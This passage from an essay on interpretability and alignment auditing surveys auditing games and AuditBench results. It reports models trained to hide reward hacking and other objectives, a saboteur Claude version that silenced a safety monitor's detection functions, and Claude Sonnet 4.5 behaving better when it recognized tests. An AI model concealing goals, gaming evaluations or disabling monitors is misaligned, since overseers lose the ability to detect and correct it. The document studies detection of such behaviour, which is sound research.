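The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They gave a language model the hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting mistakes in the program that scores a model's answers during training to get high scores without answering well. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

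Three of the four teams found the flaw, which is a good result against a model trained to hide it, but four teams is a very small sample. If every team had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from 19% to 99%. All the teams also studied the same model, so adding more teams would only give a better estimate of how easy this one flaw is to find.

The count also doesn't show which methods led to success. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks SAEs have been useful for. But Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to the model's internals. A chatbot learns to hide its goal when it writes as the assistant, but it may reveal it when an investigator has it write the user's next message instead. A team with access to the training data could also win the game by finding the goal there, without learning anything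 about the network's mechanisms.

Games between people are hard to repeat because the players can't forget the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore replaced the human teams with a language model given chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It solved the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and tended to stick too closely to its early hypotheses. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

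Pooling ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would produce at least one right answer about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to identify it among the wrong ones.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues created AuditBench to compare tools on many flaws instead of one. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version always flatters the user, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy.

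The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents about tests in which the model had supposedly shown it. Many of the models revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected those answers and had a language model rewrite them without the revealing parts. They trained some models only to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained others to avoid the original answers as well, which made those models less likely to reveal their behaviour.

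The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Needs access to internals | Success rate |
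|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text without the usual chat format. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's reply. Petri is an automated tool that puts a model through many invented scenarios. The helper model made a large difference because it tried many different prompts at once. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, text completion, prefilling and writing the user's messages did no better than ordinary chat.

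The other internal tools included SAEs, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How much the internal tools helped depended on how the target had learned its behaviour and its secrecy:

| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Average effect of internal tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
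| Documents | Imitating rewritten answers | 6.7 percentage points better |
| Conversations | Imitating rewritten answers | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Also avoiding its old confessions | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Also avoiding its old confessions | 3.8 points worse |

The models in the bottom row were hard to audit by any method. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

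SAEs clearly helped in some cases. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With SAEs, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of governments, it succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 15 with text completion, and in 15 with prefilling with a helper model. This model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing their tools, so the SAE result may be better than it would be on an unfamiliar model.

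Internal tools performed poorly partly because the investigator made poor use of their output. Another target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. The SAEs found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made some models report misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might use the same output better, although it would presumably also do better with black-box tools.

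The scoring is also generous. An investigator with one right guess and nine wrong ones gets full credit, while a safety team with the same list would have to rule out the nine wrong guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that Llama had oddities of its own before they trained it. An investigator could therefore find a real problem and get no credit because nobody had planted it.

### Models that know something and deny it

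*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studies models that use knowledge they deny having. One model gives advice suited to a woman but says it has no information about the user's gender. A second gives hints about a secret word without ever writing it, and a third follows encoded instructions that it won't reveal. A smaller language model had to guess the secret from a single response and the output of one tool.

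When the researchers asked the models directly for their secrets, black-box methods worked best. The researchers either started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. With either method, the guesser identified the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time (chance is 50%) and did about as well on the encoded instructions, for which it had five guesses. SAEs and similar internal tools also helped in these two cases, but less. Almost nothing revealed the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed it in English. Asking for it in another language improved the results.

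Cywiński and colleagues have a good explanation for why internal tools did worse. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations at that moment may not contain it. On ordinary requests, which require the model to use the secret, internal tools clearly improved the guesses in most cases. The same tools generally didn't help on the original model, which had no secret, so the improvement came from something the model with the secret had learned.

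Internal tools also showed no overall advantage in a related task, finding the differences between two versions of a model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE-based method with one in which a language model describes the differences in words. The two performed about equally well, though the differences the language model found were typically more abstract.

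Black-box methods sometimes fail too, and in some games no investigators reliably succeed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game in which investigators could not reliably distinguish harmless decoys from models that concealed their abilities.

### Winning without understanding

Black-box methods are strong enough that it is hard to infer from a win that the investigators understand the model. For a game described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur stopped the crashes by making the monitor's detection functions return empty results. Anthropic's investigators won the game completely,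 apparently without analysing any mechanisms.

Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five models correctly. For each of the three saboteurs, he put the chance that it was trying to harm the company above 97%. The automated summaries and scores had exposed only one of them. Petri had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but the evidence was lost when it combined thousands of transcripts. The researcher recovered that evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

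This is useful evidence about Anthropic's audits, although the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. But the researcher learned that the models sabotage code, not how their weights produce the sabotage. He could not have told from the transcripts which features to ablate to stop it, or whether a backup mechanism would take over.

Finding the flaw is evidence of mechanistic understanding only if the investigators used knowledge of the model's mechanisms and did better than a black-box baseline, as in a test of prediction. The test could also require them to identify the parts of the model responsible, predict which unfamiliar prompts will trigger the behaviour, and predict what ablating those parts will do. The team that planted the flaw could check these predictions by experiment, although it might not know the mechanism itself.

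Losing a game is an equally ambiguous measure of understanding. A team might correctly explain how a model adds numbers, plans rhymes and recalls capitals, and still miss a flaw that involves none of these.

### Traces of the planting

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. To plant a flaw, researchers usually fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further, on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this leaves marks that have little to do with the flaw itself. Their method works as follows:

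1. They run the model from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts that have nothing to do with the new training.
2. For each of the first five tokens, they subtract the old activations at the middle layer from the new ones, and average the difference over all the texts.
3. They find the words that the model associates with this average difference. They also add the difference to the model's activations while it writes, to see how the text changes.

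One of their 33 models had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The difference produced words including "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write about cat coffee.

An automated investigator with these clues identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best investigator without them did so for 39%, even though it could try 50 prompts and the first could try only 5. The investigator with the clues described the fine-tuning in detail, scoring at least four out of five, for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other. This is one of the clearest cases of internal tools outperforming a black-box baseline.

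The investigators' success probably depends on how researchers plant the flaw. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. Removing the difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data, as this explanation implies, and improved two of the three tested models on ordinary text. When the researchers mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, the investigators' average grade no longer rose above two marks out of five. Broader training, which turned a model into a general chatbot, left few traces or none.

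The results from AuditBench fit this account. Internal tools helped on some of the models trained on documents about a single behaviour, but not on models trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary chats. Cywiński and colleagues also found, in an earlier draft, that internal tools looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word because the training data contained little except the secret. They added ten times as much unrelated chat for the published version.

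Mixing in other data makes a planted flaw more realistic, but in Minder and colleagues' experiments the models also learned the planted facts less well. A flaw that the model has barely learned is a poor test of whether investigators can find one. It is also unclear how closely even a flaw planted with well-mixed data resembles one that arises over months of training on many tasks.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues had a language model search ordinary responses for odd behaviour and then edit the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, a model made a mistake in code that generates random numbers, and the proposed cause was misleading parameter names. If that was the cause, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake. The researchers measured the effect of each edit by sampling the model again, which gave them a right answer without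 planting a flaw.

They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Some copies saw only the transcript, while others could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder to read the model's activations. The researchers chose these tools because all three had helped in earlier games with planted flaws. None of the tools improved predictions about natural behaviours, and this held for two target models and three families of predictors.

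The tools usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but these were already visible in the transcript. They almost never revealed whether that part of the prompt caused the behaviour. They sometimes improved the predictor's predictions and sometimes worsened them by about as much. This doesn't prove that natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones, because the task also changed, from naming a hidden behaviour to predicting the effect of an edit. A tool could be good at one and useless for the other. Most of the behaviours were also simple, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated one, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer internal representation.

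### What a clean record proves

Suppose a team of investigators finds the planted flaw in 20 games out of 20. Its true miss rate, m, could still be well above zero. The chance of no misses in 20 independent games is (1 − m)^20, and the largest miss rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14, or 14%

To bring this limit down to 1%, the team would need 299 independent games in a row without a miss, and independence is hard to arrange. No investigator has come close to a perfect score on AuditBench, which has 56 models. A perfect score would put the limit at about 5% if the 56 flaws were independent. But the models have only 14 different behaviours, and an investigator who can recognize flattery in one model can probably recognize it in the other three. With 14 independent successes, the limit would be 19%.

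How much an audit with no findings lowers the chance that a model is flawed depends on how often investigators miss flaws and how common flaws are. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious flaw and investigators never raise false alarms. If they miss 14% of flaws, a model that passes the audit has a 1.5% chance of having one. If they miss 78%, as the automated investigators did on average with the hardest AuditBench models, the chance is still 8%, only slightly below the 10% before the audit.

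An audit that finds one flaw may still have missed others. If a model has three flaws and investigators have an independent 86% chance of finding each, they find all three only 64% of the time. Investigators in a real audit, unlike those in most auditing games, aren't told how many flaws to look for.

These figures apply only to flaws like the planted ones. A team that has found 20 planted habits of speech, such as flattery or growing enthusiasm, has not measured its chance of finding a model that sabotages one program in 10,000. Even Anthropic's 2027 goal of detecting most problems in a model requires some idea of what problems real models have. Running more games can't provide this, because people can plant only flaws they have thought of.

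### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognized

One of the most useful findings about a frontier model's internals concerned a problem that nobody had planted. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in 2025, its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, this happened because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them, not because it had become perfectly aligned.

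Anthropic's researchers looked for a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, explains that they used SAE features as well as pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that calls the following scenario fiction and one that calls it real. The difference between the activations on the two prompts gives a direction v, which the researchers can subtract while the model takes the test again:

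new activation = old activation − strength × v

Subtracting such a direction raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to roughly 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAE features did no better, despite years of work on them.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report published with the model, says that the researchers do not yet understand the mechanisms through which awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour. The features they found explained only a small fraction of the variation in whether the model mentioned being tested. They also point out that the effect doesn't require strategic deception, since recognizing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. This explanation is very incomplete by most of the criteria in the earlier sections, but it was enough to show that the score of 0% could not be taken at face value.

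Reading the model's answers could raise the same suspicion, because Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it thought it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. To settle the question without internal tools, testers would need scenarios that the model treats as real, which Google DeepMind considers very difficult to construct. By changing the activations, Anthropic could estimate what the model would do if it were less aware of being tested, without writing new scenarios. The internal tools therefore made possible an experiment that black-box methods could not easily replace, whereas on AuditBench they mostly supplied clues that prompting could also find.

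The 8% is less certain than a result from an auditing game, because nobody knows the right answer. Subtracting a direction can disturb the model's other computations, and Google DeepMind says ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this work. Eftekharizadeh's scrambled-label control would be a good check. The subtraction also removed only part of the model's awareness, so the true rate for an unaware model could be higher. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour increased in only some of the experiments.

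In every attempt to suppress Sonnet 4.5's awareness, Anthropic found that the model behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and typically better. The figure therefore does not mean that Sonnet 4.5 was worse than its predecessors. The experiment corrected an overly favorable score but did not establish how the model behaves in real use.

Later models have the same problem. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says that Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests because the model so often recognized the tests. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. The model mentions being aware of tests much more often than earlier models did, although the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

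Recent system cards also use internal tools to make claims about what a model believed, for example that it regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, warn against relying too much on them. The example is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it regarded bypassing them as illegitimate, and reading activations gives limited evidence of that. They recommend testing such claims by changing the prompt or the activations, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. They also recommend stating which conclusions a reader could have drawn from the transcript alone, a comparison that most case studies in system cards omit.

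## Why the same scores convince some researchers and not others

One attention head in GPT-2 small makes the model less likely to repeat a word from earlier in the text. Researchers found that this behavior accounts for 77% of the head's effect on the loss, or 30% to 40% if the explanation has to be more specific about how the head does it. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Neel Nanda cited this result as the best example so far of explaining what a component does on all kinds of text. Greenblatt and Shlegeris were not satisfied and replied that explanations might need "many nines of reliability". Greenblatt roughly estimated 99% for large models.

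Nobody in the dialogue disputed the 77%. They disagreed about what might be in the other 23%.

### The argument from the unexplained remainder

The sceptical argument has three premises:

1. Every explanation of a large model leaves part of its computation unexplained.
2. Dangerous behaviour may be rare, and its mechanism may lie in the unexplained part.
3. An average score puts no limit on what the unexplained part can do.

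If all three hold, no one can conclude from an average score below 100% that they understand a model well enough to rule out danger.

The first premise is true of every large model studied so far. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at about 3% or less. Even famous components are less well explained than their names suggest. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that continue repeated sequences, predicting "B" after "A B … A". The participants in the dialogue guessed that a short program doing exactly this would recover only 10% to 20% of what such a head contributes.

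The premise doesn't always hold, though. The explanation of AlgZoo's ten-parameter network leaves almost nothing out. Nanda also suspects that some of the measured remainder comes from the test. An ablation puts a model into a state it never enters in normal use, and one head may be set up to cancel part of another's output. The Redwood side saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation could be wrong. One suggestion was to retrain the rest of the model around the explanation and see whether performance recovers. This wouldn't fully settle the question, because the retrained parts might learn to do what the explanation leaves out.

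Greenblatt's 99% comes from comparing generations of models. He estimates, though he said he should double-check, that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text does no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. (The baseline is a model that predicts text only from how common words or pairs of words are.) A 90% explanation might therefore cover only abilities that GPT-3.5 already had, which were not the ones people worried about.

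Nanda called this a compelling point, but argued that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere. If so, researchers could compare the two models token by token, find those places and try to explain them. The Redwood side doubted that this would be any easier, because a task that GPT-4 can do but GPT-3.5 can't, such as a hard programming problem, uses much of the model at once.

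### What the remainder might contain

Some of the remainder is probably harmless clutter. In May 2025 Nanda described models as having some clean structure and a "long tail" of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned habits. He guessed that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but said he couldn't be sure.

His guess has some merit. To deceive people throughout a long task, a model has to plan, keep track of what they know and remember what it has told them. It uses the same abilities in ordinary work, so an explanation that left them out would score badly. But a hidden trigger that checks for one phrase or date could be tiny and contribute nothing to the average score. The second premise is therefore more convincing for hidden triggers than for elaborate scheming.

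The dialogue also gives a reason to think the remainder matters more than its size suggests. Language models contain several neurons that respond to French text, and these probably don't all do the same thing. Much of each neuron's value to the model may therefore lie in how it differs from the others, which the label "French" leaves out.

### How far an average limits rare failures

As it stands, the third premise is too strong, because an average does put a limit on rare failures. Suppose the original model gives a harmful token a probability of 99% and the replacement model gives it 0.1%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence at that position is then at least 6.8. Since the divergence is never negative:

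share of positions with a divergence of 6.8 or more ≤ average divergence / 6.8

The further-trained GPT-2 replacement model discussed earlier had an average divergence of 0.20, so up to 3% of positions could have a disagreement this large. To guarantee that fewer than one position in a million did, researchers would have to reduce the average to 0.0000068, roughly 30,000 times lower. Even then, the guarantee would apply only to the kind of text they had sampled. The argument needs only the weaker premise that the average limits how common such disagreements can be, but far too loosely to rule out the failures that safety teams fear.

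### Changing the odds without a threshold

The conclusion is about declaring a model mechanistically understood, and most decisions don't require that declaration. One participant in the dialogue doubted that there is a single threshold and proposed asking how much a given level of explanation should change the odds that a model is safe.

A simple calculation shows what that depends on. Suppose a model might be scheming, which means pursuing its own aims while pretending to cooperate, and that the mechanism is equally likely to be in any part of the model. Investigators examine a share f of the parts. If they examine the right one, they recognize the mechanism with probability r, and they never raise false alarms. If they find nothing, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of:

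1 / (1 − f × r)

With a 10% chance of scheming beforehand, the results are:

| Share of parts examined | Chance of recognizing the mechanism | Factor | Chance of scheming after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 2 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 100% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 100% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 50% | 2 | 5.3% |
| 100% | 90% | 10 | 1.1% |

Examining half of a model is therefore useful, and there is no threshold at 99%. But the last two rows show a limit to what more coverage can achieve. If investigators would miss the mechanism half the time even when examining the parts that contain it, examining 99% of the parts is no better than examining half of them perfectly.

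This fits the sceptical side's claim in the dialogue that even much better interpretability would be unlikely to shift the odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten. Researchers might rewrite a whole model as a huge program in which every step makes sense on its own, and still miss an interaction among thousands of steps that amounts to scheming. In the formula, f would be 100% but r would still be low.

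Assuming that the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere could make the estimated chance of finding it too high or too low. Researchers tend to explain the easy parts first, so a subtle mechanism is more likely to be among the parts they haven't reached. But scheming may involve many parts. If it had five, any one of which would give it away, researchers who examined a random half of the model would find at least one about 97% of the time.

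Evidence of danger is also easier to obtain than evidence of safety. The sceptics accepted that interpretability might produce inputs that lead a model to try to seize control. One such input would be convincing evidence of danger even if researchers understood little else about the model.

### Searching the remainder

Researchers may also be able to rule out some kinds of plan without fully explaining a model. People can already do this by reading the model's written reasoning, even though it doesn't reveal how the network produced the words. The sceptics were unsure whether the same would work for activations, and wanted someone to test it soon. They proposed, among other tests, training a model to adopt a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code, then seeing whether researchers can discover the condition from the model's internals and write an example that triggers the tone. Nanda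 thought this might be feasible with good SAEs, by looking for surprising connections to a feature for sadness.

A commenter on the dialogue suggested looking for small sets of variables that almost completely determine some other part of the model. Suppose that four numbers at layer 20 determine whether a model refuses a request. Researchers studying refusals could then ignore everything about the earlier layers except how they affect those four numbers. This would be real progress even if nobody knew how the model computed the numbers. The relationship would have to be very precise, since one that holds 95% of the time leaves room for exceptions. The commenter regarded 99% as a sensible everyday standard.

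Researchers can't easily find out whether any such search would catch real scheming, because they would have to test it on models trained to scheme. If the trainers may use only simple methods, these models may be much easier to catch than one that schemes naturally. If they may use any method, the test may be too hard, because they can design the model to defeat the particular tools being tested, which a naturally scheming model might not do. Nobody has shown how to set a difficulty between the two.

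### The same gap in black-box testing

A common argument for interpretability is that only it could reliably expose a deceptive model, because such a model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal computations seems much harder. Nanda once believed this, but in 2025 he called it an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning that people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a standard they don't apply to interpretability. Behavioural tests can miss deception, but so can SAEs with large errors. He expects neither approach to become highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people, at least without major breakthroughs. By highly reliable, he meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

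Nanda aimed the criticism at interpretability enthusiasts, but it applies equally to a sceptic who rejects a 90% explanation because of the missing 10% and then trusts a model because it behaved well in tests. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, which would mean up to 300 failures in a million conversations a day. The tests also leave out every situation that the testers didn't think of.

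Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods. If two methods each miss 20% of flaws and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If they miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing. A method that misses many flaws can still be worth using if it catches some that the others miss. This is a good argument for using interpretability in safety work, but it doesn't support the claim that anyone understands the model, since two detectors can catch 96% of flaws without explaining any of them.

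Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, makes a similar choice, though he is sympathetic to the field. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on huge amounts of adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. He mentions a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. People noticed the problem in its behaviour and corrected it through training and system prompts, with no publicly known use of mechanistic analysis. In August 2025 he couldn't point to a clear success for interpretability in safety. Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, published soon afterwards, is a better candidate than anything he had, although it explained very little of the model.

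### A dilemma for ambitious interpretability

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defines the ambitious goal as fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares ordinary experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger may see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Similarly, he thinks knowing a model's mechanisms could distinguish between explanations that look the same from outside, for example by showing whether the model is scheming.

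The commenter who doubted that arbitrary questions could be answered also sees a dilemma in this goal. The commenter argues that no person can hold all of a model's detail in mind, and that someone who looks up only the relevant part must still rule out hidden structure elsewhere. If good heuristic arguments are enough instead, the commenter asks why the goal should still be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

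The demand to rule out hidden structure is the part most open to challenge. Engineers often rule out interference without knowing every detail of a system. For example, an operating system stops one program from writing to another's memory, so a programmer can ignore the other programs. But people designed that barrier. In a transformer, every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, and researchers would have to discover whether training had produced any barriers, such as the small sets of variables described above. Whether anyone can meet the demand therefore depends on how modular trained networks are, which nobody yet knows for frontier models.

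Potts offers some encouragement by noting that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists attempt to understand far less accessible ones. A computer could check every part of a network, but the commenter wouldn't count that as full human understanding, because another system would be doing the work.

The disagreement over whether heuristic arguments count as ambitious is partly about terminology. The commenter likes most ambitious research, thinks it is more likely to carry over to very different future systems, and suspects that both sides would recommend much the same work. The term matters more for success criteria than for choosing research, because someone who has only good heuristic arguments can truthfully report strong evidence about a model but cannot claim to understand it fully.

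Gao doesn't think the field needs to settle this first. Full understanding has no watertight definition, but neither does artificial general intelligence, and benchmarks have still guided very rapid progress in AI. As long as the strictest interpretability metrics are far from saturated, he counts a better score as progress. His intermediate target is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He expects that reaching it would teach researchers how to produce an interpretable GPT-2.

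The comparison supports Gao's view on progress, but not on whether the goal has been reached. It is also weak because a higher score on a programming benchmark usually means that a model writes better code, which people want anyway. A circuit with higher faithfulness is valuable mainly if it leads to something else, so researchers have less reason to care about the score if they doubt that it will.

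Another reader of Gao's essay defends the ambitious approach by arguing that pragmatic methods typically find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimize against it, which encourages models to hide the signal. In this reader's view, understanding the cause could let developers fix the problem at its root. The reader also thinks research is "promising" if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, whereas Google DeepMind wants results within about ten years and especially values work that produces them in two to five. Two people could agree that inserting an SAE reduces a model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the compute. They could still disagree about whether this is a failure or a promising start, because they expect to have different amounts of time.

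### Judging by results on tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team would judge attempts at reverse-engineering by what they achieve on tasks, not by their approximation error. The team starts from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. The future models it cares about don't exist yet, so it picks a "proxy task" on a current model, such as suppressing this behaviour in one that already shows it. A proxy task is good enough if success would make the researchers believe they were closer to the goal. The team advises trying the simplest methods, such as prompting, first and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

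The team also warns that a method can do well on a proxy task and still fail at the real goal. Suppose researchers test a lie detector on transcripts in which a model writes something like "I should lie now". A detector that recognizes only such admissions would score very well but fail on a model that lies strategically. The team recommends regularly asking how the task might differ from the real goal, and testing methods on other data.

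A detector that catches 99% of the lies in a benchmark may miss every lie of a kind that the benchmark lacks, just as an explanation that scores 99% may miss one mechanism. Still, people can see what a task score means in practice, which is hard with a figure for loss recovered.

The team accepts any falsifiable prediction as a test of understanding, in addition to auditing games, so tasks don't have to be about control. For instance, researchers claimed that a single direction in the activations determines whether a model refuses requests. If so, anyone can check that ablating that direction makes the model comply with harmful requests.

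A forum post titled *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the two kinds of measurement can't coexist in practice. Interpretability methods have a large overhead, yet researchers compare them with black-box methods that don't. The methods that survive will be those that win this comparison, whether or not they produce any understanding. The post argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

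Weight-sparse models have some of the clearest circuits in the field, but they are so expensive to train that they would do worse than other methods in almost any comparison of practical results. Setting practical results aside has failed too, as the DeepMind team found when it concentrated on how well SAEs reconstruct activations. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested a compromise they called industrial policy, after government support for young industries. Funders would back mechanistic work for a time even when other methods give better results, on condition that researchers eventually compare the methods honestly.

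### Exact claims about limited inputs

In January 2026 Neel Somani proposed a different end point, which he calls debuggability. He objects that explanations people find clear may be wrong, and that a purely scientific understanding doesn't require anyone to be able to repair the model. He would have researchers choose a precisely defined set of inputs and do three things:

1. Locate the mechanism behind a behaviour, and search for counterexamples in which the behaviour occurs without the mechanism or the mechanism is active without the behaviour.
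2. Repair the mechanism so that the unwanted behaviour disappears from the whole set, without damaging anything else there.
3. Certify the result with a proof that covers every input in the set.

Somani compares this to software security. Nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash, but engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely. He rejects the idea of proving that a model will never produce harmful output. He also doesn't expect a model to have only one correct explanation, and accepts two different accounts of a circuit if each is exact over the chosen inputs.

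A proof over every input would avoid the third premise, because it wouldn't rely on an average. However, the set of inputs is hard to choose. If it contains all additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, researchers can run the model on all 10,000 and certify the answers without understanding how the model works. There are about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so a proof covering all of them would have to reason about the network's structure. Existing verification programs can do this for small networks with simple components. Attention is the main obstacle in transformers, and Somani suggests replacing it with something easier to verify. His proposal is most useful for sets that are too large to enumerate but simple enough for a proof, and it is not yet clear how many important behaviours fall in that range.

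Attackers won't keep to the chosen inputs either. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether researchers might be able to explain a model on each of many small regions of data but find no single explanation that holds for all of them. If so, a patchwork like Somani's might be the best anyone could get, and an auditor would need to know how the model behaves on inputs that no patch covers.

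### Five measurements in place of one

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* responds to these disagreements by scoring every claim on five dimensions, on the grounds that none is sufficient alone:

| Dimension | What researchers check |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance a method assigns to a part matches the effect of changing that part |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for |
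| Stability | Whether the finding survives new random starting points, small changes in settings and reworded prompts |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether people who read the explanation can predict the model's behaviour or repair its errors better |

Two of the survey's measures go beyond the criteria in the earlier sections. Specificity compares the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour with its effects on other behaviours:

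specificity = effect on the target / sum of effects on the target and all control behaviours

If ablating a circuit changes refusals by 0.6 and grammar by 0.2, its specificity is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If five control behaviours each change by 0.2, specificity drops to 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.0), or 37.5%. Researchers therefore have to choose the controls in advance, or they can raise the score by leaving some out.

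The other measure tests whether an explanation helps anyone:

explanation utility = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people predict a model's answers correctly 70% of the time with an explanation and 62% without one, the explanation's utility is 8 percentage points. A fluent explanation that doesn't improve their predictions scores zero.

This framework should make disagreements easier to locate. Greenblatt might object to an explanation's completeness, while a pragmatic researcher might ignore that and look at utility. Averaging the five scores would be a mistake, because an explanation that scored 0.95 on four dimensions and 0.2 on completeness would still get a respectable 0.8. Even with separate scores, the framework can leave parts of a model unexplained, because its measures are mostly averages over prompts that show one chosen behaviour. A model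 can do well on every dimension for every behaviour researchers have thought to examine and still have behaviours they haven't examined.

### What the stated goals would require

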